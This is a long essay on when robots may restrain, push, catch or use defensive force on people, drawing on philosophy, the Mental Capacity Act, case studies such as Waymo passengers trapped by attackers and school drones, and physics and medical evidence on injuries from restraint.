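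Louis's falls also affect his daughters-in-law, who had to nurse him. Mill's protection covers only conduct that concerns nobody else, and Draper and Sorell think that people who depend on others have some reason to spare them unnecessary work. That seems to justify an alarm, but it doesn't justify restraint. If it did, a robot could stop any old person with a family from climbing a ladder, because nearly everyone who breaks a hip is a burden to somebody.

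### Wheelchairs that overrule their drivers

Some people would have less freedom if machines always obeyed them. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) points out that safety concerns can keep these adults from getting a powered wheelchair. The paper evaluates an add-on that uses computer vision to keep the chair from hitting obstacles and plays audio prompts to help the driver get around them. Someone who would otherwise have no powered chair is clearly better off with this one, even if it sometimes won't move when they want it to.

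*SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet et al., 2021) tested an infrared anti-collision module on people with neurological disabilities who already drove powered wheelchairs. It compared driving with and without the module on three increasingly difficult circuits, with the number of collisions as the main measure. The reason for stopping these drivers is closer to Mill's, since a man whose hand slips on the joystick does not want to hit the door frame. Incapacity can't be the reason, because many such drivers are presumably able to decide for themselves.

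However, a collision count does not measure whether drivers wanted the interventions. People sometimes mean to touch things, such as when they push a door open with the footrest. A chair that prevented this would have fewer collisions but leave its driver stuck in the corridor. For someone who cannot walk, that is not very different from being held by a robot. It would be worth also counting the stops that drivers tried to override, and giving an override switch to those who can use one sensibly.

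### A legal test for restraint

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a legal test for restraining people who cannot decide for themselves. It applies to people aged 16 or over who are unable to make a particular decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. They count as unable if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. Carers must assume that people can decide until there is proof otherwise, and neither old age nor an unwise choice is proof by itself. The Act would therefore not justify an owner's use of a robot to restrain the man on the stepladder.

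The Act protects carers from liability if they take reasonable steps to find out whether the person can decide, and reasonably believe that the person cannot and that they are acting in the person's best interests. They are still liable for negligence. If they use restraint, section 6 also requires that they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and that it is proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is.

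Restraint here means using or threatening force to make people do something they resist, or restricting their movement whether they resist or not. The government's explanatory notes on section 6 give pulling someone away from the road and fastening a seat belt as examples. Under this definition, a robot that stands in a doorway is restraining anyone who wants to go through, even if it never touches them.

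To illustrate the test, suppose a woman with dementia opens her front door at 2 a.m. in January, in her nightdress. When her robot asks where she is going, she says she is late for work at a school she left in 1999. She probably cannot weigh the risk of going out now, though she may be able to decide at noon whether to sit in the garden. If a recording of her daughter's voice would persuade her to turn back, the robot does not need to block the door. If it would not, standing in the doorway for a few minutes until a care worker arrives seems proportionate, since she could freeze or walk in front of a car. Gripping her arms is probably not proportionate unless she reaches the road. If she puts on a coat and sits on the step, the robot has to back off, because the notes require it to reduce restraint as the risk falls.

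Goodall's formula also multiplies likelihood by seriousness, so a large enough expected harm would justify holding anybody. But the Act gives no protection to a carer who holds someone they know is able to decide, however likely and serious the harm.

### Could a robot have a reasonable belief?

The Act protects "a person" who does the restraining, and a robot is not a person, so a human being must hold the belief. A remote operator can easily do so, because the operator sees the woman through the robot's camera and hears what she says about the school before deciding to block the door. The Sharkeys wondered how the law would view a carer who used a remote-controlled robot to restrain someone. Presumably the same conditions would apply as if the carer had used her own hands.

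Restraint is much harder to justify legally if the robot acts by itself. The daughter who set it up may reasonably believe that her mother can't judge the danger of going out at night, but the Act requires that belief at the time of the restraint, and the daughter is asleep when the robot acts at two in the morning. She might argue that her act was switching the robot on, but she would then have to show that every restraint it might use was proportionate to dangers she had not yet seen.

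A robot could do much of what makes a carer's belief reasonable. It could ask the woman where she was going, explain that it was night, check a minute later whether she remembered, and try the recording before it blocked the door. It might do this more patiently than an exhausted relative, and it could keep a record for a court to examine. Parliament could replace "reasonably believes" with a requirement that the robot's evidence would have convinced a reasonable carer. How often the robot would misjudge that evidence is a separate and difficult question.

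The woman's best interests are harder to judge, because carers have to consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values and, where practicable, her family's views. Her daughter could tell the robot some of this in advance, but could hardly cover every situation. For now, the most defensible arrangement is probably for the robot to stand in the way and call a person, who decides whether it should stay there.

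If this happens every night, the issue is deprivation of liberty as well as restraint. The Act does not let carers deprive people of their liberty without a court order or a formal authorisation, except in some emergencies. The Sharkeys feared that robots could lead to "imprisonment in the home without trial", and these procedures are the sort of safeguard they had in mind. From 2014, the courts treated people as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. A robot that watched a woman all day and blocked her door at night could easily have met that description.

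The Supreme Court abandoned this test in June 2026. According to government guidance, assessors must now weigh the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how carers impose them, and whether the person objects (*UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, 2026). People who lack legal capacity may still be able to consent to confinement if they have a basic understanding of it and can express that they are content. Three charities called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*).

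The guidance counts attempts to leave as a possible objection, so a woman who tries the door every night may be objecting to her robot keeping her inside. It also warns that compliance does not automatically mean consent. This is important because a robot can turn her back every time without tiring, and after two hundred attempts she may stop trying even if she still objects.

### Agreeing in advance

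Some of Draper and Sorell's participants settled the conflicts in the stories by assuming that the old person had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived. Draper and Sorell also think it reasonable to hold people to such an agreement if they know what the robot can do, have a say in which functions they get, and know how to refuse or withdraw their co-operation. They suggest a trial period too.

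An agreement of this kind could cover physical intervention. The man on the stepladder takes tablets that make him dizzy for an hour, and on Monday he agrees that the robot may hold him if he tries to climb during that time. On Thursday he takes a tablet, forgets about it and starts to climb. The robot holds him, and he orders it to let go. Holding him seems much easier to justify than it would without the agreement, because he made the rule himself while he was thinking clearly.

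If he can cancel the agreement whenever he likes, though, he will cancel it once he is on the ladder. If he can never cancel it, he has given up part of his future freedom, and Mill thought the principle of liberty could not allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Being held by a robot for an hour is far less serious than slavery, but it would still be wise to let him cancel with a day's notice.

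He may also have agreed under pressure. One professional carer in the focus groups would have told Louis that letting the robot report his falls was "the bare minimum" for supporting him at home. Another participant wanted people to sign that they accepted the robot instead of going into a care home. Carers are entitled to set some conditions for their own work, but most people would sign to stay out of a care home, so their signature is weak evidence that they want a robot to hold them.

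In *Robots in aged care*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warns against relying too heavily on old people's choice to have robots, because other people's design decisions shape the options open to them. If the only robot on the market restrains its users, someone who buys it for help with shopping has not really chosen to be restrained. The maker could partly meet this objection by selling the robot with restraint switched off and letting buyers turn it on separately for each situation.

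Dementia makes an old agreement harder to interpret. Suppose a woman writes at 75 that the robot may keep her indoors at night, and at 84 she fights to get out. The Mental Capacity Act requires carers to consider both what she wrote and what she wants now, and neither automatically takes priority. A valid advance refusal of medical treatment, however, would bind them, because it overrides the protection from liability that section 5 gives carers, according to the explanatory notes.

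An agreement also covers only the person who made it. A neighbour who climbs the old man's ladder to change the bulb for him has made no such agreement, and neither has anyone who walks past a delivery robot in the street. If they seem able to decide for themselves, a robot may stop them only long enough to point out a danger they have not noticed.

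## Should a robot use force against an attacker?

Pointing out the danger does not help when the danger is a man with a knife. To protect a woman from him, a robot has to act against one person for the sake of another. It could injure the attacker, who will probably fight back. Unlike a physical hazard, he can also learn how the robot behaves and plan around it. By contrast, a robot that pulls a child out of a pond acts against nobody, and one that stops a man from climbing a ladder weighs his freedom against his own safety.

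Most people think a defender may injure an attacker if that is necessary to save the victim. The usual explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), is that the attacker is *liable* to defensive harm, meaning that he has no right against it in these circumstances. He has no grounds to complain about the injury or demand compensation for it. In the trolley problem, by contrast, the one person on the side track keeps all his rights, and only a much greater good could justify killing him. The First Law does not distinguish between people who are liable to harm and people who are not.

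### Four conditions

Defensive force is normally justified only if the threat is unjust, force is necessary to stop it, the force used is proportionate, and the defender reasonably believes all this. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) reduces American self-defense law to a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportional response.

Suppose a man stands two metres from a woman, holding a knife and demanding her bag. The threat is unjust, but a robot on the corner sees only a man, a knife and a frightened woman. It would see almost the same thing if two film students were rehearsing, or if the man had just taken the knife away from the woman.

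A reasonable belief can be wrong, as in Jeff McMahan's example of a homeowner who has heard on the news that a murderer has escaped from prison. When the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell to ask for the phone because his car has broken down, she aims a shotgun at him. Her mistake is easy to excuse. It would be harder to excuse the maker of a robot that did the same using a camera and a list of wanted faces, because the maker wrote the rule in advance and had time to consider mistaken identity. As with restraint under the Mental Capacity Act, a robot acting alone could not hold the reasonable belief, though a remote operator could.

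The robot may use force only while an attack is imminent or under way. It may not tackle a man for threatening to come back tomorrow, and once an attacker has dropped his knife and run away, it has to let him go, because chasing him would no longer defend anyone.

Necessity means using the least harmful option that would work, which depends on the odds. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance. Killing him then seems necessary, but perhaps not if breaking his arm would work 70% of the time. On one influential view, the attacker's injuries also count for less than other people's. The robot should then choose the effective option with the lowest total

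$$C = h_w + h_b + d\,h_m$$

where $h_w$, $h_b$ and $h_m$ are the expected injuries to the woman, to bystanders and to the man, and *d* is a discount between 0 and 1. Goodall's formula for cars amounts to setting *d* at 1, so it would sacrifice one of the woman's fingers to save two of the man's.

The force a robot uses must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. If only potentially lethal force could stop a slap, the victim has to endure the slap. A robot as heavy as Unitree's H2-X, which weighs about 70 kilograms, could easily use too much force in a shoving match outside a pub, though a knife attack would justify much more. Bystanders have stronger protection than the formula gives them, because the good done must exceed any harm to them by a wide margin. A robot therefore should not throw a knife attacker into a pushchair, even if it has no other way to stop him.

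### When two people are struggling

A robot will often arrive after the fight has started. Suppose a man attacked a woman, she took his knife, and she is now kneeling on his chest with it in her hand. A robot that simply protects the unarmed from the armed would pull her off and free her attacker.

Even a robot that saw a fight from the beginning would not always know whom to protect. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man, who then attacked him with a knife. The court found that Rowe had revived his right to self-defence by stepping back after the kick. The person who struck first may therefore be the one entitled to protection, but a robot might mistake his step back for preparation to kick again.

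The discount in the formula shrinks as the robot becomes less sure who the attacker is. Suppose *d* is 0.2 (an invented figure) and the robot is 95% sure that the man attacked the woman. On average, his injuries get a weight of 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.24. If the robot is only 50% sure, the weight rises to 0.6. The woman's injuries get the same weight if one of the two must be the attacker, so the robot then has no reason to side with either of them.

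If a robot can't tell who started a fight, it should act in a way that makes sense whoever did. It can shout, call the police, stand between the two people and take the knife from whoever has it. Taking the knife isn't neutral, though. If a woman is holding it and the man is twice her size, it may be the only thing keeping him off her. A robot that takes it from her becomes responsible for protecting her, so it can't then stand back and wait for the police.

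### A defender that can survive a stabbing

Human defenders use force partly to save themselves. A police officer may shoot a man with a knife because the man could stab the officer next. A robot can't justify force this way because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it is property and has no right of self-preservation. They want robotics companies to advertise that in a physical conflict between a person and a robot, the person's well-being always comes first, even if this means destroying the robot.

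This changes which force is necessary. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a victim can escape a murderer by pushing him off a ledge, which would break the murderer's leg, or by jumping off, which would break the victim's own arm. It seems that the victim may push, even though a broken leg is worse than a broken arm. But a robot that had to push or jump should jump, because jumping would cost only a repair bill. For the same reason, it should grab a knife by the blade if that would hurt the attacker less than twisting his wrist.

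Standing between the man and the woman is also a more realistic option for a robot than for a person, who may well die stepping in front of a knife. The robot can put its back to the woman, take the blows on its arms and retreat with her toward a shop door, without hurting the man. He may be able to get round it, and a robot that is easy to knock over may land on her. It also has to keep out of her way if she tries to run. But it only has to last until she gets away or help arrives.

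The robot may sometimes defend itself for someone else's sake. The encyclopedia describes Valerie, who is about to save Billy's life when an attacker tries to break her finger. Since she can't rescue Billy with a broken finger, she may use more force than protecting her finger alone would justify. If the knifeman starts smashing the robot to get at the woman, the robot may resist for the same reason. If he is smashing it because he hates robots, and nobody else is in danger, the robot should not resist.

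A robot may also have less right than a human victim to use force against attackers who can't help what they are doing. Some philosophers deny that a man acting on a delusion has lost his right not to be harmed. Others allow his victim to fight him anyway, because people may give extra weight to their own lives and the lives of people close to them. A robot has no life or family to favour, and it can't diagnose a delusion on the spot. It should therefore be as gentle as it can with every attacker.

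A robot's maker is partly responsible for what the robot can do. Suppose a man expects someone to try to kill him, and he carries a gun but deliberately leaves his Taser at home. When he is attacked, his only defense is to shoot, but philosophers doubt that he can call the shooting necessary. A company that sold a bodyguard robot with a powerful kick but no loudspeaker to warn attackers would be in much the same position.

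### Drones against school shooters

In June 2022 Axon, the American maker of the Taser, announced that it would develop a Taser-armed drone to stop school shootings. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, called the system "remotely operated" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Axon to halt taser drone project after ethics board resigns in protest*, 2022), so a person would presumably have given the command to fire. But Axon also planned to station the drones in schools and public places and have AI-powered surveillance activate them.

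A few weeks earlier, Axon's AI ethics board had voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial, in which police would have used the drone only when it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. Nine members resigned after the announcement. They objected to the constant surveillance and wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. Smith maintained that the drone could save lives, but Axon paused development, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

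Another company has since put drones in schools. Mithril Defense, a startup in Austin, Texas, sells a system called Campus Guardian Angel, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted at least nine schools due to get it this year: five in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado. The first was Deltona High School in Florida, where remote pilots can now send out drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*

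According to Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026), the school planned to keep 39 drones, each about the size of a pizza, in armoured boxes in its hallways. When a teacher presses an alarm button, pilots in Austin fly the drones by camera, aiming to reach the gunman within 15 seconds. The pilots can then use the drones to distract him with noise, shoot pepper balls at him or ram him. An AI camera that detects a weapon can also raise the alarm, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), but people still fly the drones.

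The four conditions are fairly easy to meet when a gunman is already shooting. The threat is clearly unjust, and pepper gel is clearly a proportionate response. The police usually take minutes to arrive, and a teacher who confronts the gunman may die, while it hardly matters if he shoots down a drone. These are good reasons to use a machine if it works.

Nobody had used the drones in a real shooting when Blad reported on them in May. They can break some windows but can't get through a closed door. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told her that gunmen move very quickly and that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate the attacker. The pilots could also mistake a plain-clothes officer with a drawn gun for the gunman. Pepper gel in the officer's eyes would do much less damage than a bullet, but it could incapacitate the one person able to stop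 the shooting.

Dorn would first ask a school whether it had already done everything more likely to prevent deaths. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, compares the drones to sprinklers. Schools hold fire drills and keep extinguishers, he says, but he wouldn't send his children to a school without sprinklers. The comparison is too favorable to the drones, because sprinklers have a long record of putting out fires and an attacker, unlike a fire, can hide.

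Police forces also use remotely piloted robots and drones, mainly to inspect suspicious packages and to send video from fires and armed standoffs. These machines keep officers out of danger without using force on anyone, but they have met opposition. Zhu and colleagues note that police have often sent robots to patrol poor, Black neighbourhoods, and that some residents saw them as one more danger. A robot that can grab people is unlikely to increase trust among those who already distrust the police.

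### Owners who pick fights

A bodyguard robot can also protect the wrong person. The encyclopedia describes a man who wants to punch his rival, so he insults the rival's mother and waits for the rival to swing first. The philosopher Kimberly Ferzan argues that the man may not defend himself against the punch, because he deliberately provoked it. If he owned a bodyguard robot, it could punch the rival for him. The robot might record only the rival's punch, and a maker who wanted to please customers would have little reason to make it examine what the owner had said.

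The robot's arrival may also start a fight. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a robot keeps a polite distance behind someone walking home alone at night, then speeds up to overtake. The person may reasonably feel threatened and could be entitled to destroy the robot. A robot that rushes toward two people arguing could frighten both, including the one it came to help.

A robot that only blocks would reduce both problems. If it never strikes anyone and never follows a person who is leaving, it is much less useful to an owner looking for a fight. It should also say what it is doing as it approaches, and slow down if it has time. Blocking won't stop every attacker, so a robot limited to it will sometimes fail to protect victims.

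### Taxis that stay put

A robotaxi that stops when someone is close to it can trap its passengers with an attacker. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a case from San Francisco in January 2026. Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding in a driverless Waymo car when a man began punching its windows and shouting that he wanted to kill them. The car stopped because he was close to it. Waymo's support line told the passengers that it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which drew him far enough away for the car to leave.

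In May, two men attacked another Waymo in the city while Sherman Watson was inside. The car stayed where it was after one of the men grabbed the bumper, and remote support refused Watson's request to move it while the men smashed the windows, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson couldn't sound the horn.

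The rule that a driverless car stops for people needs an exception, because anyone can use it to trap a passenger. It is otherwise an excellent rule, since nearly everyone who steps in front of a car is just crossing the road. Waymo calls attacks like the one on Fulop rare, and some passengers have been glad that there was no driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo was stuck for about five minutes in Los Angeles while five men banged on the windows, thought a driver might have panicked and made things worse.

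SFist (2026) asked whether Fulop's car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the man. Running him over would have been unnecessary while the locked doors and windows were holding. It becomes easier to justify once the glass is breaking and he is threatening to kill the people inside, though by then the crowd may include innocent people. Before that point, the car could sound its horn, play a warning that the police were coming, or reverse if the road behind was clear, all without driving at anyone.

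Somebody has to decide whether an emergency is real, because a passenger in a hurry could claim that a slow pedestrian was attacking the car. Phil Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Gazetteer SF for *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* that a human driver is also the "captain of the ship", a role nobody fills in a robotaxi. He doubts that an ordinary call-centre worker could understand the situation in time. He thinks a small team of crisis specialists who could take full control of the car might be better, although the industry isn't ready to settle who would be responsible for their actions. If a specialist can see a man smashing the windscreen and an empty road behind the car, it is hard to think of a good reason to leave the passenger there.

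## What can happen to a person whom a robot pushes, catches or holds?

A robot that pushes, catches or holds a person can injure them, even when it was right to step in, because it has to apply force to their body. Some interventions don't involve contact, as when a robotaxi reverses away from an attacker without touching anyone. When contact is needed, the amount of force depends mostly on how much time the robot has.

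### Pushing an adult

Suppose a robot has to move a 70 kg adult one metre to the side, out of the way of a reversing lorry, and has 0.8 seconds to do it. Assume that the person starts at rest and neither helps nor resists, and that the robot pushes evenly all the way. The acceleration and force are then

$$a=\frac{2d}{t^2}=\frac{2\times 1}{0.8^2}\approx 3.1\ \text{m/s}^2,\qquad F=ma\approx 220\ \text{N}$$

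A force of 220 newtons (N) is about the weight of a heavy suitcase. By the end of the one-metre push, the person is moving at 2.5 m/s, a jogging pace, but has not had time to start stepping that fast, so a fall is likely. A steady push of about 70 N at chest height would tip over an adult who stood rigid (if the push came 1.2 m above the ground and the edge of the feet was 12 cm from the body's centre line), so a person pushed with 220 N could stay upright only by stepping very quickly.

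The force falls with the square of the time available:

| Time to move the person 1 m | Force | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 875 N | 5 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 220 N | 2.5 m/s |
| 1.6 s | 55 N | 1.25 m/s |

If the robot has 1.6 seconds, it can steer the person away at walking pace with a firm hand on the back, but if it has only 0.4 seconds, it has to throw the person.

To prevent the fall, the robot could grip the person, accelerate for the first half metre and brake for the second. But that takes about 440 N in each direction, more than a 70 kg robot can manage from a standing start. Bolli and Asada, in *Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)* (2025), expect a coefficient of friction of 0.5 on ordinary household floors. With that much friction, the robot's feet would slip at about 340 N. So a light robot may be able to push someone out of danger but not stop them falling afterwards.

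### Tackling a child

A running robot can hit much harder. Suppose a 70 kg robot runs into a 20 kg child at 3 m/s and carries the child along. If nothing else pushes on them during the collision, the momentum stays the same, and the standard collision formula, which Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive for robots and people, gives their common speed:

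$$v=\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v_0=\frac{70}{70+20}\times 3\approx 2.3\ \text{m/s}$$

Here $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the masses of the robot and the human, and $v_0$ is the robot's speed before the collision. If the child reaches 2.3 m/s within 0.05 seconds, the average force is over 900 N, nearly five times the child's weight. If the force builds up as it does in a spring, it peaks at almost 1,500 N. If a wall or the pavement then stops the child in another 0.05 seconds, the child takes a second blow of the same size.

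A 1,500 kg car rolling at about 8.5 km/h would knock the child to the same speed as the robot would. In a scene like the one in Unitree's video, with a slow car, the robot may therefore hit the child about as hard as the car would have. The dive could still be worth it, because a car can go on to run the child over. But the robot hits the child just as hard if the driver was about to brake anyway.

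The robot could soften the impact by letting its arms give way as they close around the child, as good human catchers do without thinking. If the arms give by 25 cm, the contact lasts about 0.17 seconds and the average force drops to 280 N. The robot would also have to keep hold of the child and land on its own back, which is harder than reaching the child in time.

### How hard may a robot touch someone?

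The best-known limits on contact between robots and people are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) released it in 2016. According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits rest largely on tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find out when the pressure began to hurt. The specification allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second as for longer ones. ISO copied these limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2, its 2025 standard for industrial robot installations.

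*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists sustained force limits of 210 N for the back and shoulders and 140 N for the chest. For brief contact, these limits double to 420 N and 280 N.

Whether the 220 N push meets these limits depends on how one reads them. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the higher limit to the first half second of sustained contact and half that limit afterwards. On this reading, a 0.8-second push on the back slightly exceeds the limit for the last 0.3 seconds, and a push on the chest far exceeds it by the end. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, instead distinguishes the limits by whether the person can get away. The lower limit applies to a clamped hand, and the higher one to an arm that the robot merely knocks aside. On this reading, the whole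 push might pass, but a firm grip would get the lower limit because it counts as clamping.

The tackle exceeds the specification's limits on any reading, since its 900 N is more than three times the chest's limit for brief contact. The specification also treats each part of the body as a spring and limits the energy that part may absorb. For a brief blow to the chest, the limit is about 1.6 joules. If the robot's whole 70 kg is behind the blow, it may hit an adult's chest at no more than about 0.35 m/s, a slow shuffle that would not get it to the child in time.

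These limits are a poor guide to rescues, though, because they mark the point where contact starts to hurt, and most people would accept a sore shoulder to avoid being hit by a lorry. They are also designed for factories. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that they cover intentional as well as incidental contact, but a worker who deliberately guides a robot's arm is in a different position from someone the robot deliberately shoves. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare, law enforcement, household products and lifting people from the industrial standard's scope, along with hazards that arise where the public or non-working adults have access. The standard therefore does not cover children and frail old people, whom a robot would most often have to rescue.

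The limits also apply only to contact with the robot, and hitting the pavement may well do more damage. A head that drops freely from 1.6 m hits the ground at about 5.6 m/s, more than twice the speed of the person in the first example. A robot could stay within every limit in the annex and still cause a fall that breaks an old woman's hip. A sensible test for a rescue robot would allow some pain, set injury limits by age and frailty, and count injuries from the landing.

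### Catching someone who falls

Catching a person looks safer than pushing one, because the person being caught is already falling. People also often need catching. Bolli and Asada cite figures showing that nearly 14 million Americans aged 65 or over, about one in four, fall each year.

The force needed to catch a person rises quickly as they fall. In a quarter of a second of free fall, a person drops about 30 cm (a toppling body starts more slowly). Stopping an 80 kg man within the next 10 cm then takes about 3,100 N, four times his weight. If the robot already has hold of him when he starts to drop, it only has to bear his weight, about 785 N.

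Bolli and Asada designed MIT's E-BAR to catch people early in a fall. It has a heavy wheeled base and two padded arms that reach around the person from behind in a U shape. Four airbags on the arms inflate to grip the hips. In research they cite, old people took an average of 688 milliseconds from losing their balance to starting to descend. The fall could be predicted reliably about 250 milliseconds before the descent, so the airbags had 250 milliseconds to inflate.

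The airbags hold the person by friction. On each side, at least 110 cm² of airbag presses on the hip at a pressure of 70 kilopascals, and the friction coefficient between skin and cotton is about 0.51. The upward force is

$$2\times 0.011\ \text{m}^2\times 70{,}000\ \text{Pa}\times 0.51\approx 785\ \text{N}$$

which is just enough for an 80 kg person. The pressure is about a fiftieth of what usually causes a bruise, although old people bruise more easily. But the calculation has no margin for someone who is already moving downward. If the airbags closed a quarter of a second late, the person would probably slide through them.

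Bolli and Asada tried the robot in six household situations, including a fall, after consulting three caregivers and four elderly people. The user set off the airbags with a wireless joystick, and the system could not predict falls. The university's ethics board restricted the tests, so an adult volunteer took the place of an elderly one in the riskier tasks. The airbags steadied the user, but small leaks kept them from reaching full pressure, so the user slipped down onto the fork formed by the robot's arms. The elderly users had no bruises or other injuries, but the robot never had to catch one of them in an unexpected fall.

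The robot did better at the easier tasks. MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand* reports that it supported an older volunteer who was bending down and reaching up to a shelf, and lifted the volunteer over the edge of a bathtub. Its designers believe it is the first robot that can catch a falling person without a harness or wearable device. They may be right, but someone who has just tripped can't be expected to find the button.

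E-BAR's base alone weighs 110 kg, to keep the robot from tipping when someone leans or falls on it. A humanoid like the H2-X weighs less than the man in the example and stands on two feet, so it might catch him and then fall on top of him. *FallGown* (2026) avoids that problem with a soft, inflatable wearable for preventing falls, which has no heavy base to tip over and is always within reach. But people have to wear it, and Bolli and Asada report that old people overwhelmingly dislike harnesses and other devices that restrict their movement.

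### Holding someone

Robots have hardly ever restrained people, so the best evidence comes from hospitals, care homes and the police. Restraint can injure or kill even where it is permissible. Kersting, Hirsch and Steinert (2019), in *Physical Harm and Death in the Context of Coercive Measures*, reviewed 67 studies of psychiatric patients. The studies reported death more often than any other harm. Fourteen described cardiac arrest after pressure on the chest, nine described strangulation, mostly by belts or bedrails, and eight described blood clots in the lungs. Most of the studies covered single cases or small groups, so they can't be used to estimate how often restraint kills.

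The figures for injuries are better. Staff who held patients with their hands injured them in 0.8–4% of cases. In one British clinic, 1,427 holds caused 14 injuries, or about 1%, but 11 of the 75 patients in the study were hurt. If a robot held a woman with dementia every night and caused injuries at the same rate per hold, it would injure her three or four times a year. She might struggle less than a psychiatric patient, but her bones would probably be weaker.

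Restraint often hurts staff more than patients. In another of the British studies, it injured the patient in 4% of incidents and a member of staff in 17%. This is a real argument for using a robot, because damage to a robot matters much less than injury to a person. But a nurse whose arms are tired has a reason to try talking to the patient again, whereas a robot can keep holding until its battery runs out.

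In the most frightening cases, a struggling person suddenly dies. Tyr, Lindeman and colleagues (2025), in *Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden*, found 52 such deaths between 1992 and 2024. In 90% of them the person was lying face down, and in 69% there was evidence of stimulant use. Most happened during restraint by the police, and six involved nursing staff.

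Experts still disagree about the cause, and Tyr and colleagues propose a two-phase explanation. First, violent exertion makes the blood dangerously acidic, so the person must breathe hard to survive. Then restraint makes it harder for the person to breathe and for blood to return to the heart, and the heart stops. Blood samples from 15 of the cases had an average pH of 6.52, against a normal 7.35–7.45. Doctors took these samples around the time of the cardiac arrest, usually most of an hour after the struggle began, so some of the acidity may have come from the arrest itself.

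A Canadian study in Kersting and colleagues' review, however, found no ill effects from lying face down and one death among those lying face up. It compared positions in 3,564 police restraints of people with mental illness. But Sweden, with about ten million people, had fewer than two of these deaths a year, so a study of that size could easily miss the danger.

If the Swedish explanation is right, a robot's designer should worry about the obvious rule of gripping harder when the person struggles harder, because the struggle may be an attempt to breathe. Limiting the force wouldn't solve this, since the records of about a third of the Swedish cases mention no pressure or manual hold. A robot should never hold anyone face down or lean on anyone's chest or back, and it should loosen its grip if the person is exhausted or has trouble breathing.

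### Straps, and whether they prevent falls

A hold that lasts for hours has other risks. Baandrup and Kruse (2024), in *Investigating the association of mechanical restraint with somatic harmful outcomes*, studied 13,022 Danish psychiatric patients whom staff had strapped to their beds at least once. They compared the 30 days after a restraint with other times in the same person's life:

| Outcome within 30 days | Relative risk | Restraints per additional case |
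|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 5.5 | 4,043 |
| Pneumonia | 5.5 | 3,945 |
| Injury | 2.3 | 3,240 |
| Blood clot | 4.4 | 8,231 |

Comparing people with themselves rules out differences such as sex or a lifelong illness, but staff may still strap patients down when they are most unwell, and so most likely to die anyway. When Baandrup and Kruse compared the restrained patients with patients who had experienced other kinds of coercion, they found no significant increase in any of these outcomes. However, deaths, injuries and cardiac arrests were more common the longer the restraint lasted, which suggests that the restraint caused some of the harm. It also suggests that being held by a robot for a few seconds is much less dangerous than being held all night. Danish staff watch strapped patients continuously, which prevents the patients from strangling themselves as they slip out of the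 belt. A robot that held someone would need to monitor them at least as closely.

Carers usually restrain old people to prevent falls, and a household robot would probably do it for the same reason, but there is little evidence that restraint works. Möhler and colleagues' 2023 Cochrane review, *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints*, covers 11 studies with 19,003 participants, aged about 85 on average. Where care homes changed their policies and trained staff to avoid restraint, the number of residents restrained at least once dropped by 14%, and the number restrained with belts dropped by 46%. Reducing restraint made little or no difference to falls or injuries from falls, though the certainty of this evidence was low.

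A 14% reduction is small, so even if restraint prevents some falls, the trials might not have detected the effect. That explanation is less convincing for the drop in belt use. Restraint may even cause falls, because people who spend their days sitting still get worse at walking. One of the German studies in Kersting and colleagues' review found that restrained and unrestrained patients fell equally often, but that restrained patients broke more bones.

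All the trials took place in care homes, and a belt isn't the same as a robot that catches someone's elbow on the stairs. But similar harm could follow if a robot stopped an old man from getting up whenever he looked unsteady. It might prevent a fall that day but leave him too weak to stand within months. It would be better for his legs if the robot walked beside him with an arm out.

### When stopping isn't safe

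When something goes wrong, most robots go into a safe state, which usually means standing still. Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could satisfy the safety standards just by staying switched off. Switching off works for an arm bolted to a factory floor, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. A 70 kg humanoid that topples from a standing position releases about 600 joules. A person underneath could take a good part of that, far more than the limit of 1.6 joules for a brief blow to the chest.

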